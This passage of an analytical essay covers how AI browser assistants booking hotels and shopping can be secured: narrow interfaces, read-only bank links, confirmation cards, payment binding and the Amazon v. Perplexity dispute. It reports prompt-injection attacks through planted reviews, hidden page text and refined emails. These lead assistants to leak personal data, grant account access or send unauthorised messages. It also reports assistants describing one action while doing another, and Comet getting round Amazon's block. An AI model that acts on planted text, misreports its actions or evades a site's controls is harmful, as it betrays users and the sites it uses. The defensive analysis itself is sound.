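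Yang and Hu built three versions of the interface. The broadest exposed the application's documented operations with their original settings. The middle version offered one tool for each common job, with restricted inputs. The narrowest took a request from the assistant in ordinary language, and a program on the server matched it to a permitted job, filled in a fixed set of fields and discarded the rest.

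| Interface | Flaws still exploitable | Legitimate jobs supported |
|---|---|---|
| Documented operations | 95% | 92% |
| One tool per job | 91% | 84% |
| Plain-language requests with fixed fields | 39% | 46% |

The narrowest interface blocked most of the attacks but supported only half of the legitimate tasks that the broadest one did. A hotel site with an interface this narrow might be safer, but it might prevent an assistant from requesting a late check-in.

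Some of the improvement came from better control of inputs. Yang and Hu separately examined 17 flaws connected to tasks that all three interfaces supported. Of these, 9 were exploitable through the narrowest interface and 16 through the broadest, mainly because the narrowest interface's fixed fields dropped the harmful part of the request. So a site may be able to keep a function and still restrict what an assistant can send to it.

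The choice of assistant mattered much less. Three commercial assistants, in their October 2026 versions, differed by at most 4.5 percentage points, and no refusal by any of them prevented a flaw from being exploited. In one refund case, the assistant supplied steps that the attacker had left out. Yang and Hu designed the interfaces themselves, so the percentages don't estimate how many real sites are vulnerable. The results do suggest that a site can't rely on the assistant's judgement for its security. Even if an assistant only has permission to view bookings, the site must still check whose booking the assistant has asked for.

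### How banking apps stopped asking for passwords

Banking has partly moved from shared passwords to limited access. Budgeting apps used to ask customers for their online banking passwords, then log in as the customer and copy the balances from the page. An app that only needed to read transactions could often move money too. Many banks now offer a separate connection for these apps, usually through an intermediary such as Plaid.

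According to *Plaid connector*, a help page from the programming service Replit, the user chooses a bank from a list, logs in with that bank, and can later revoke the permission. Keverenge (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*, reports that Claude uses a Plaid connection to analyse up to two years of transactions. The connection is read-only, so Claude cannot move or invest money, and the user doesn't give it a banking password. Bank of America had recently warned its customers against sharing passwords with AI assistants.

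Instinct has adopted the same arrangement for users in the United States, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026). This is clearly better than handing over a bank login, but it limits only the bank connection. Users can also give Instinct a credit card and access to stored passwords, so it could still reserve a table with a $200 no-show fee.

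Read-only access carries a privacy risk too. American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users* quotes a commentator, Lerner, who distinguishes access to transactions from access to passwords but asks what data the AI model will keep. Revoking the connection doesn't necessarily delete that data, as Instinct's users found with their email.

The banking precedent is weaker for bookings, because assistants in banking only read the accounts, whereas booking a hotel creates a reservation and usually commits the user to pay. The change in banking also needed the banks' cooperation, which AI assistants don't always get. Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that some of the largest US banks restrict AI assistants' access while smaller ones are opening up.

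### A bad choice within the limits

Even a permission that fits the task exactly leaves the choice of hotel to the assistant. It could book a noisy room in Phoenix, an hour from the user's meeting, for the right dates and at $290 a night, and the booking would pass every check. In Kim and Kim's Amazon test, the assistant picked the first item in the results, which may or may not have been a sensible purchase.

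Choosing well is still difficult for the strongest models. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants 77 tasks on the live web, such as finding a bag under $75 suitable for a full day's backpacking. Any answer that met conditions fixed in advance passed. The best two systems passed 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). The standard was strict, and it covered recommendations, plans and other finished work, not purchases. Even the high-scoring systems lost more marks on research than on any other part of the work, often because the assistant claimed more than its cited page supported. An assistant could make the same mistake about a hotel's parking or distance from the airport.

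The tasks also included unstated needs that a user would expect an assistant to work out. For instance, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota would need advice on preparing for the cold. A scope can't enforce these needs unless the user writes them down. The user could add conditions for distance, noise and parking, but would soon be doing much of the work of choosing the hotel.

Requiring free cancellation would be more practical, since a booking site can check it. The room may cost more, but a user who dislikes the assistant's choice could cancel after reading the confirmation email.

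## Web pages that give instructions to the assistant

Someone can also deliberately make an assistant pick the wrong hotel. While the assistant looks for a room in Phoenix, it reads text from hotels, advertisers and past guests, and any of them can include instructions meant for it. A person would probably find such text odd and ignore it, but the assistant might act on it while logged in to the user's account.

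A person looking at a hotel page can easily tell its parts apart because the price is in large type beside the room, the reviews have guests' names on them, and the advert is off to one side. The assistant's software turns all this into text or a screenshot and adds it to the same input as the user's request. Training can teach the model to give the user's words more weight, but the price, a review and a planted instruction are all still part of that input. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) calls language models' inability to distinguish data from instructions a "fundamental limitation". A page can also contain text that the browser never displays, so a user watching the screen may see nothing wrong.

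If text on a hotel's page steers the assistant into booking a $450 suite, the assistant is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It uses the authority the user gave it through the session to book a room the hotel chose.

Barth found a similar weakness in cookies, and websites already defend against it, usually by checking that a request came from the site's own form. Hossen (2026) points out in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that this check can't detect an assistant's requests, because the assistant opens and submits the genuine form.

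The planted text can also be on a site other than the booking site. Browsers stop a script on one site from reading another, but an assistant can read a page on one site and then act on the next, carrying information between them. Hossen cites a 2025 disclosure by the browser company Brave about Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant. A user asked Comet to summarise a public page, and a comment on that page led it to read a one-time password in the user's mailbox and post it back.

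### Fake shops and a planted review

Some early tests needed no planted instructions. In August 2025 the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet filled in the stored address and card details and paid. In others it refused, or left the checkout to the user. Guardio also gave it a fake email from a bank, and Comet, without warning the user, followed the link to a phishing page, which imitates a real site to collect passwords. Guardio sells protection against online scams, and the product it tested is now more than a year old, so these tests are weak evidence of how often current assistants would fail.

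In the fake shop, Comet did what the user had asked, so it wasn't a confused deputy. It failed to detect that the shop was fake, as people often do. A list of approved shops would have prevented the purchase, but it would also have excluded any honest shop that wasn't on it.

In *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?*, Kankaala, who works for the security company F-Secure, describes a test that used planted text. Kankaala built a mock marketplace with several sellers and a shopping assistant that ran on Claude Haiku, a cheap model. The assistant's memory held the user's name, address, card details, date of birth and part of a Social Security number. One planted product review led to a phishing page.

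In 12 of 100 runs (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 20%), the assistant opened that page and submitted the user's personal details. It almost never told the user afterwards. Kankaala deliberately gave the assistant vague instructions and an older model, arguing that companies will economise in the same way. That prediction comes from a company that sells security software, and the result is weak evidence about better-protected assistants. Keeping the user's Social Security number out of the assistant's memory would have helped with any model, since an assistant doesn't need that number to buy a coat.

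Kankaala also found that Haiku didn't seem to follow crude commands to ignore its instructions. When the planted review worked, it was because it was relevant to the shopping. A test that uses only crude commands could therefore make an assistant look safer than it is.

### Access that the user never asked to grant

Hossen, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, tested whether text on an unrelated page could get an assistant to press the approval button on an OAuth-style consent page. Pressing it would give another company's software access to the user's account, which would have longer-lasting effects than a bad purchase.

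Hossen tested two scenarios in June 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In the first, the user asked only for a summary of a page, but text planted on the page led to a request for access on another site. The assistants granted the access in all 53 runs. In the second, the user asked the assistant to finish any pending setup tasks, and the page supplied an outside address to receive the account's future billing notices. The assistants registered the address in all 20 runs. When Hossen replaced the planted text with harmless text, the assistants did neither in any of 92 runs.

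Hossen then gave Haiku a written rule that only the user's request could authorise an approval. Seven of ten attacks still succeeded. On another version of the pages, whose code marked the planted text as untrusted, the same rule cut the successes to one in ten. Real attackers don't label their text this way, and the labels may not explain the whole difference because the two versions also differed in other ways.

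A check on the website's own server did much better. Before each run, the server received a list of the approvals that the user's request allowed. The list was empty when the user had asked only for a summary. The assistants tried to complete the unauthorised action in all 70 runs with this check, and the server refused every time. It also allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. An equivalent check for the Phoenix booking would compare the hotel, dates and price with the user's limits, much like the one in Kim and Kim's prototype.

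The planted text could still reach the user through the assistant's final report, which listed approving the access as a next step in 49 of the 53 runs where the server blocked an approval. A user who trusted the report might then press the button themselves, and the server would have no basis for blocking it.

These were small experiments on Hossen's own server, which had no login or second confirmation step. Each scenario in the main test used a single piece of planted text. With less direct wording on the labelled pages, Haiku granted access in four of ten runs and an older OpenAI model in none. The result of 73 out of 73 shows how reliable a well-chosen text can be, but most hostile pages would probably succeed less often.

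### The developers' figures

Developers report much lower attack success rates, usually for stronger models with more protection. The most detailed figures for browsers come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its July 2026 system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, covers 129 simulated browser tasks with ten attack attempts at each. The table gives results for models using extended thinking, which means they reason at length before acting.

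| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Tasks with at least one success, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

Auto mode combines a filter on what the assistant reads with another on what it does. Anthropic's Cowork product always runs at least the first filter, so the figures without protections describe the models rather than the product customers use. But the July browser results don't include the first filter on its own, which is the protection a customer without auto mode would have.

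Zero successes in 129 tasks is an excellent result, though it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.8% of tasks. The attacks may also have been outdated. Anthropic says in its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that its browser attacks came from tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who practised on the current model and its filters would probably do better. Anthropic has since released newer models, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

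The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to find attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes its 41 scenarios, some of which used mock booking systems. Gray Swan then collected attacks that worked on several models and tried them on others. By September, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1. The chance was 4.1% when the model was operating a graphical interface, as it would on a hotel site.

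The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others scored between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 20.0% in July on an earlier version of the test. Anthropic published these comparisons and had an interest in the results, although Gray Swan ran the September test. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Opus 5's score rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, when Gray Swan used a larger collection of attacks and ran the model with some of Anthropic's general safety filters on.

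The other developers had published less about their products when VentureBeat compared them in June 2026. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks through its connections to other services, and Google gave no prompt injection figures for Gemini 3. Customers choosing a browser assistant that month couldn't have used the three companies' own reports to compare them.

### Why one per cent is still a lot

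A 1% success rate sounds low, but an assistant may read dozens of pages to book one hotel. If each hostile page has a 1% chance of success, and the outcome on one page doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one success in *n* hostile pages is

1 − 0.99^*n*

This comes to about 10% for 10 hostile pages, 50% for 69 and 63% for 100.

Most web pages aren't hostile. If one page in a thousand is hostile, and 1% of hostile pages succeed in their attack, a user whose assistant reads 100 pages has about a 0.1% chance of being successfully attacked. Many people would accept that risk for a hotel booking. But a million such errands would produce about a thousand successful attacks, and the attacker doesn't need to know who any of the users are.

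The formula assumes that outcomes are independent, but Anthropic's own results suggest they aren't. If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 3.7% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 40 of the 129 tasks. They succeeded in only 11, and in those they worked more than 40% of the time. At the same average rate, this clustering makes a given user less likely to encounter a successful attack. It also means that someone who finds an attack that works can expect it to keep working and can copy it onto many pages, in which case the average would no longer be 3.7%.

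### What the defences cost

Developers can train a model to give less weight to text that doesn't come from the user. A review, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), finds that this reduces the risk without removing it, and that researchers mostly tested it on models outside working assistants. Such training can also make a model more likely to follow some injected instructions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) compared an ordinary Llama model with SecAlign, a version trained to resist them. The user had asked only for a task such as summarizing emails. When an email claimed that the assistant had permission to reply, the ordinary model replied without the user's authority 54.0% of the time, and SecAlign did so 88.2% of the time.

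On a different set of emails, neither model sent anything it shouldn't have. But SecAlign reported only 54.6% of the planted instructions to the user, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model. A user would want to hear about an attack even if it failed. SecAlign is only one model, and Anthropic's recent results suggest that other developers' training can work much better.

Filters are separate programs that check a page before the assistant acts on it, or check the action. In Anthropic's September coding tests, a filter on incoming text cut the success rate of attacks against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%. Filters do less well when the hostile text looks like normal business. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tried two of Meta's filters on 8,400 emails, half of which claimed an authority that the user hadn't given. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the filters scored 0.43 and 0.59.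 This was a hard test, because Meta built them to catch more obvious attacks. However, a filter strict enough to catch every such email would also block honest ones.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Anthropic's filter passes hacking-related requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which is easier to trick. In the coding tests, the older model handled 95% of the requests that got an answer, and all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 went through it. The problem was much smaller in tests closer to booking a hotel, where the older model took over less than 10% of the time.

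Another approach keeps page text away from the model that makes decisions. One model could read the hotel pages and fill in a form with the price, dates and distance from the airport, and a second model, which never sees the pages, could choose from the forms. An instruction planted on a page would then not reach the second model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds this kind of isolation effective but notes that it makes combining information from different sources harder. In Phoenix, the second model wouldn't learn about building work next door unless the form had a field for it. A hotel could still lie about its distance from the airport.

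Limiting which sites the browser can open can protect the user even if the model doesn't recognise an attack. A browser restricted to the marketplace couldn't have opened F-Secure's phishing page. However, the restriction prevents the assistant from comparing prices elsewhere, and the assistant may get stuck if a hotel takes payment through another company's site. It also doesn't stop a review on the booking site from affecting a purchase there. For that, the user needs limits on actions, such as blocking cancellations, or an assistant that searches while logged out. Text on a hotel page can still affect a logged-out assistant's search results, but the assistant has no open account to misuse.

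Hossen's server check works even when the assistant has been completely fooled, but only if the website supports it. The site has to identify the session as one an assistant is using and receive the user's limits through a channel that no web page can alter. The user also has to be specific. A request to "complete any pending setup tasks" authorises nothing under Hossen's rule, so the server would refuse even a legitimate address until the user typed it in.

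### Can better models solve the problem?

Recent test results give some reason for optimism. In Anthropic's unprotected browser test, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and 3.70% of the time against Opus 5, released in July. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers. Boris Cherny of Anthropic was more careful and called it "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Hossen's experiments, when the user named one account and the page requested access to another, Haiku approved the wrong one in all five runs, but GPT-5.5 noticed the mismatch and declined in all eight.

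The Decoder also noted that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue this in detail. They reject the idea that an attack is an instruction hidden in data, because honest messages contain instructions too, and an assistant that ignored them all would be useless. They argue that the test should be whether the action is appropriate, which often depends on facts the assistant can't see.

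Suppose an assistant receives an email saying that the Phoenix hotel has closed for repairs and that guests should book elsewhere. Rebooking is sensible if the email is true but a mistake if a competitor made it up. An assistant that has only the email can't tell which is the case, so it must rebook with the same probability, *q*, in both. It therefore acts on the false email with probability *q* and ignores the true one with probability 1 − *q*. These two error rates always add up to 1, so better training can lower one only by raising the other.

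The assistant in this example could phone the hotel, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that such checks can settle the matter. Their proof doesn't establish that two indistinguishable cases will always exist, because that depends on what the assistant can verify. They predict that such cases will become more common as assistants do more without supervision, which seems likely.

They also tested how easily an attacker could exploit the gap by having another AI model write emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revise them after each failure. The assistant's user hadn't authorised it to send anything, but the attacking model got it to send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. The attacking model had access to the assistant's instructions and could make up to 45 attempts at each scenario, which is more than most criminals would get.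 Still, its first email worked in 61.4% of cases, and the best emails also worked on GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time without any changes.

The low and high figures differ partly because the tests count different things as attacks. In Gray Swan's competition, the harmful action was always something the user would plainly not want. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used actions that would have been fine if the claims in the email had been true. A model can become very good at refusing the first kind of action while remaining poor at refusing the second. Bookings involve many actions of the second kind, since a user might choose a higher price or a different date if the hotel were full.

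So better models should keep reducing the number of assistants that hand over a password because text on a web page instructed them to. These models will have more trouble with a plausible claim on a page that the plan has changed. Some claims are easy to check. The total at checkout shows whether the room costs $290, and a call to the hotel shows whether it is open. But only the user can confirm a claim that they have agreed to pay $450.

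## Asking the user to confirm before the assistant acts

In a confirmation, the user approves a particular action before it takes effect. For example, the assistant could stop before paying $450 for the Phoenix room and ask whether the user had really agreed to that price. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey of 21 commercial systems, 15 of which rely on approvals while the assistant is working.

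A confirmation can fail in three ways. The assistant may describe the booking wrongly, so the user approves something they don't want. The price, dates or refund terms may change between the approval and the booking. Or the user may have seen so many requests that they approve this one without reading it.

The confirmation request must also appear where the assistant can't answer it. In Hossen's study, assistants pressed an approval button on a web page themselves. In *Invisible Consent*, browser assistants accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they responded to a consent screen.

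### When the assistant writes the summary

In many products, the assistant writes the description of the action that the user is asked to confirm. If it has misread the dates on a hotel page, it will probably repeat the mistake in that description. If it has followed a planted instruction, it may describe a harmless action and carry out a different one. The security company Checkmarx demonstrated this attack on coding assistants in 2025 and called it Lies-in-the-Loop.

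*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) borrows from digital signatures the principle that people should see exactly what they are signing. A separate program, the mediator, should base its description of the action on the action itself and include every fact that matters for security. The assistant must not be able to alter the display or answer for the user, and the approval must cover only that action.

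Weng designed the mediator for coding assistants. It works as follows:

1. The mediator intercepts a command before it runs and decodes any part that is disguised.
2. It lists the command's important effects, such as deleting files or sending data to another computer. If it can't determine the effects, it labels the command "uninspectable".
3. It asks the user about any command that is risky or uninspectable.
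4. If the user approves, it stores a hash of the command, a short fingerprint that changes if the command does. It refuses to run anything with a different hash.

A prototype let through, without a warning, 10.0% of 1,330 published examples of how to misuse ordinary programs. It marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as uninspectable. Both figures depend on the mediator's list of trusted programs. A longer list would reduce needless confirmation requests but let more misuse through.

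The prototype covers only the analysis and the hash check. Weng assumed that the interception and the secure display would work, and did not test the system with real assistants. A hotel booking should be easier to describe than a computer command because it has fewer possible effects, but the mediator would have to understand each site's forms.

### A confirmation card in the browser

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built a similar system for web browsers, including the display that Weng had only assumed. Their browser does the following:

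1. It labels everything from the web page as untrusted, to keep it separate from the user's request.
2. When the assistant is about to submit a form, the browser reads the form and records the type of action, the destination, the recipient and the amount.
3. It flags a recipient or amount that the user never mentioned. It also flags any submission when the user asked only for information.
4. It displays the record outside the web page, where the page can't change it, and makes "Deny" the default choice.
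5. If the user approves, the browser checks the recipient and amount again as the request leaves. It blocks the request if either has changed.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 attacks and 11 ordinary tasks. They compared it with no confirmation and with an ordinary confirmation that described the action using the page's own label. The table combines the results for five models.

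| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Description taken from the page | 72% | 77% |
| Card built from the action itself | 0% | 78% |

The ordinary confirmation was almost useless against these attacks because the attacker could influence what the user saw. The 0% result came from a test with a simulated user, a program that refused every action the card flagged as high risk. The test therefore measures how well the browser detected attacks and gives no evidence of how many people would heed the warning.

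The rule for flagging amounts also works badly for some errands. The user in the Phoenix example asked for a room under $300 a night but never mentioned a total, so a correct booking for $840 would get the same warning as a fraudulent one, and the simulated user would refuse it. People who saw that warning on every hotel booking would soon learn to ignore it.

### When the rate rises from $280 to $310

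Even an accurate summary doesn't help if the assistant then does something else. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collected 17 security advisories about flaws that the makers of three assistant products had since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the assistant did, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts it depended on had changed.

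Some of the software that developers use to build assistants allows an action to change after the user has approved it, so developers can introduce this problem without noticing. Kodathala and colleagues tested how such software handles approvals and found the problem in four of the eight cases where they could measure it.

Binding prevents this by limiting the approval to a fixed record. For the Phoenix booking, software that the assistant doesn't control would display a record like this:

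| Detail | What the user approves |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The chosen hotel, one standard room |
| Dates | 20 to 23 August, three nights |
| Amount | $280 a night, $840 before tax |
| Cancellation | Free until 18 August |
| Validity | One booking, within 15 minutes |

Suppose the user approves this record and the rate rises to $310 before the assistant submits the form. The software checks the booking again, finds a total of $930, and stops because the record allows $840. The approval is now void, so the software has to display a new record and ask again. The user might still want the room, but $310 is over their original limit, so the assistant shouldn't decide for them.

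A change in the cancellation terms should also void the approval, even if the price stays at $280. The final check in Irshad and colleagues' browser compares only the recipient and the amount, so it would miss this change, as well as a switch to September at the same price.

Under strict binding, if the rate drops to $270, the record no longer matches and the user has to approve the lower price. The record could instead set a maximum of $299 a night and fix everything else, so that the booking would go through at $270 but not at $310. Kodathala and colleagues allow something similar for repeated actions, where a user can leave the amount open up to a cap but must always specify the recipient.

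Some changes can't be detected from the browser. A booking site might identify the room by a code and look up the price on its own server when the request arrives. The assistant would then send the same request whether the price was $280 or $310, so checking the request wouldn't reveal the change. In *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, Zhang calls this problem stale consent and proposes trial runs of risky actions to show their effects before the user approves them. A booking site would have to support these trials, and the price could still change immediately afterwards. It would be safer for the site to check each booking against the approved record, much as Hossen's server did.

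The approval must also work only once, so that a dropped connection can't cause a double booking. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a system in which an assistant that presents the same approval twice gets permission to act only once. The approval also lapses if circumstances change, for example if the company blocks a supplier before paying its invoice.

### Payment codes tied to one amount and payee

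European banks already use a form of binding. Kodathala and colleagues explain that, under a 2018 EU regulation, the code that authenticates a remote payment must be linked to a specific amount and payee. The payer has to see both, and a change to either invalidates the code. Where the rule applies, a code for paying the hotel $840 could not authorise a payment of $930.

A confirmation tied to a specific transaction is much safer than an ordinary one-time code. If an assistant persuades the user to hand over an ordinary code for one purchase, it can use that code for another.

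A payment code doesn't cover a booking's dates or cancellation terms. An $840 booking would pass even if it were for the wrong month or non-refundable. A hotel that takes payment at the desk may not request a code when the assistant books. Mandates, the signed records that payment companies are developing, can include more of what the user wanted.

Leaving details off the confirmation screen makes mistakes harder to catch. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a fairly attentive person who approved or refused actions. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the screen showed only the payee and amount, and 6% of the time when it showed everything. The researchers had to guess how often a person would overlook each kind of error, so the difference is more informative than the exact percentages.

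### Sending the request to the user's phone

Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval adds protection only if someone who has taken control of the assistant can't produce it. A "yes" in the assistant's own chat window fails this test. They built a system that moves the decision to another device:

1. The assistant sends the action it wants to take to a gateway, a program on a separate computer.
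2. The gateway turns the action into a fixed record and checks its rules. These either allow the action, refuse it or require the user's approval.
3. If the user has to approve, the gateway displays the record on their phone. The assistant gets only a reference number.
4. The user approves with a passkey, a cryptographic key on the phone, which signs a hash tied to the record.
5. The assistant returns with the reference number, and the gateway carries out the stored action once. If the assistant sends different details, the gateway refuses.

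Kodathala and colleagues tested a system that ties the user's approval to a record. In simulated tests, attacks that changed an action after approval never succeeded against this system, but always succeeded when the approval wasn't tied to a record. The researchers then had the assistant lie about what it was doing in 609 test cases. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the assistant wrote the description of the action, and 3% of the time when the system's gateway wrote it.

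The second result assumes that the user compares the gateway's record with what they asked for. The phone also displays the assistant's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. For a simulated user who believed that explanation, the new system was no better than the old one, and 54% of attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%, so it is probably best left out.

Kodathala and colleagues also put 15 language models in the user's place, since some products already let a model approve actions. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the assistant's description and 98% when they read the gateway's record. In one case, the assistant left an extra recipient out of its description of an email. All 15 models approved the email when they read the description but refused it when they read the record. With the record, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests,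 mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Excluding those refusals, the rate was about 2%.

The phone itself made no measurable difference compared with a secure display on the computer running the assistant. This is unsurprising because the tests never gave the attacker control of that display, which is when a phone would help most. No people took part in these tests.

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard that already lets companies send approval requests to a user's phone. Ordinary OAuth requires the user to open the site's permission page in a browser. With CIBA, the assistant's server contacts the site's authorisation server, which sends a request to the user's phone and issues an access token if the user agrees. This would suit someone who asks an assistant to wait for a cheaper hotel room, then closes their laptop.

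CIBA provides weaker protection than the gateway. Kodathala and colleagues point out that it issues a bearer token and does not produce a signature over the details. The service asking for approval also supplies the details the user sees, so if the assistant's server sends the wrong dates, the user may approve a request that doesn't match the booking.

Otsuka and colleagues object that CIBA is too slow for autonomous assistants. That is a serious problem for a company whose assistants perform thousands of actions a day, but a hotel booking might need only one or two approvals.

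### Approval by habit

All these systems rely on someone reading the request, and the best evidence on whether people do comes from software development. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, reported 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove people are careless.

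In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one confirmation request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Someone spending $840 of their own money would probably be more careful, and a hotel price is easier to judge than a computer command. But most testers missed the danger even early in the session, so showing people fewer requests may help less than hoped if they still don't read them.

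The content of a confirmation request may also affect how users respond. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may not have read the plans more carefully, since a plan gives them more to disagree with. Still, a request that lists the hotel name, dates and total price is closer to a plan than to a request for permission to click a button.

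Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, which checks actions automatically and blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. Anthropic was testing its own product, and consent is harder to judge than an obviously dangerous command. Anthropic reported that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses it examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

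An attacker can also exploit habit by sending many requests. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, this always worked against their fairly attentive approver when requests were unlimited. With limits, it still worked 45% to 60% of the time.

### Where current products ask

Anthropic has been reducing the number of confirmation requests in its browser extension. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Claude now automatically approves actions it considers safe, though users can turn this off. Automatic approval is the default in the extension's side panel. Users who choose manual approval there get a request before each action, according to Anthropic's permissions guide.

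Anthropic's published rules on purchases are inconsistent. The *Claude in Chrome* product page lists purchases, financial actions and anything irreversible as steps that need the user's approval. The permissions guide includes purchases among the actions Claude can't take at all. Under either rule, Claude shouldn't pay for the Phoenix room on its own. It is less clear whether Claude would ask before cancelling a refundable booking, which the user could perhaps rebook at a higher price.

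OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked users to confirm high-impact actions and required them to watch it work on certain sites. Spur, a software vendor, reports that OpenAI replaced it in July 2026 with ChatGPT Work, which asks before making bookings or payments. Such a request would have covered the restaurant table that Instinct reserved without approval, but perhaps not the flight it cancelled. Knowing that an assistant will ask also doesn't help users much unless they know who writes the summary they are approving and whether the approval still holds if the price changes.

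### Which steps need the user

An assistant saves people little work if they have to approve every click. Frequent requests can also make people less safe. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a dilemma in which people approve by reflex when asked too often, but an assistant can do irreversible damage if it asks too rarely.

The usual reply is to ask only about actions that are costly or hard to undo. In the Phoenix errand, the assistant could search, filter and compare rooms without asking, but would need approval to pay for a non-refundable room or cancel an existing booking. This compromise seems sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked, 35% when it asked about everything, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Most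 of the attacks that succeeded in the last case used actions that the system allowed without asking. The ranking also depended on how quickly people were assumed to tire of requests.

Costly actions can also be hard to recognize, as with the $200 restaurant table. A hotel booking with free cancellation is easy to undo until the deadline passes. The assistant should therefore ask before making any booking that could lead to a later charge, or at least remind the user before free cancellation ends.

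Several harmless actions can also add up to something the user wouldn't want. An assistant might reserve three refundable rooms while it looks for a better one, then fail to cancel two of them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes showing the user the combined result of the next action and those before it. Kodathala and colleagues use a simpler rule. By default, their gateway asks the user to confirm again once an assistant has spent $200 or taken five actions, other than reading information, within ten minutes.

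For the Phoenix hotel, one confirmation request just before the final button would address most of the risk. The user should also be able to correct the booking then. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes some development tools that already let people edit an action as well as approve or reject it. A user who notices that the meeting starts a day later could change the arrival date to 21 August, and the software would check the new price and cancellation terms before asking for confirmation again.

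## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission an assistant needs

A shop may not want an AI assistant using its site, even when the user has confirmed every detail of a purchase. Amazon objected to this use by Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser, and sued in November 2025. The case tested whether a customer's permission is enough under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, or whether the assistant's developer also needs the site's permission. In August 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Perplexity for now. It found that Perplexity had probably never entered Amazon's computers, so it didn't have to decide whose permission counted.

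### From a letter to a lawsuit

The two companies had clashed before over "Buy with Pro", a feature Perplexity offered in November 2024 that placed customers' Amazon orders through a few accounts Perplexity ran itself. Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, complained that this broke the rules of Amazon's Prime membership and could make it hard for customers to return goods. Kaba is Amazon's lawyer, so the letter gives only Amazon's side. By his account, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI assistants out of the store until the companies had settled on terms.

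Comet uses the customer's own account, so Amazon sees only the customer. Amazon could have closed the accounts behind Buy with Pro, but it can't close the accounts Comet uses without shutting out its own customers.

Amazon noticed the assistant in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to make it identify itself. Perplexity refused, and Amazon blocked the assistant. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got around the block within 24 hours.

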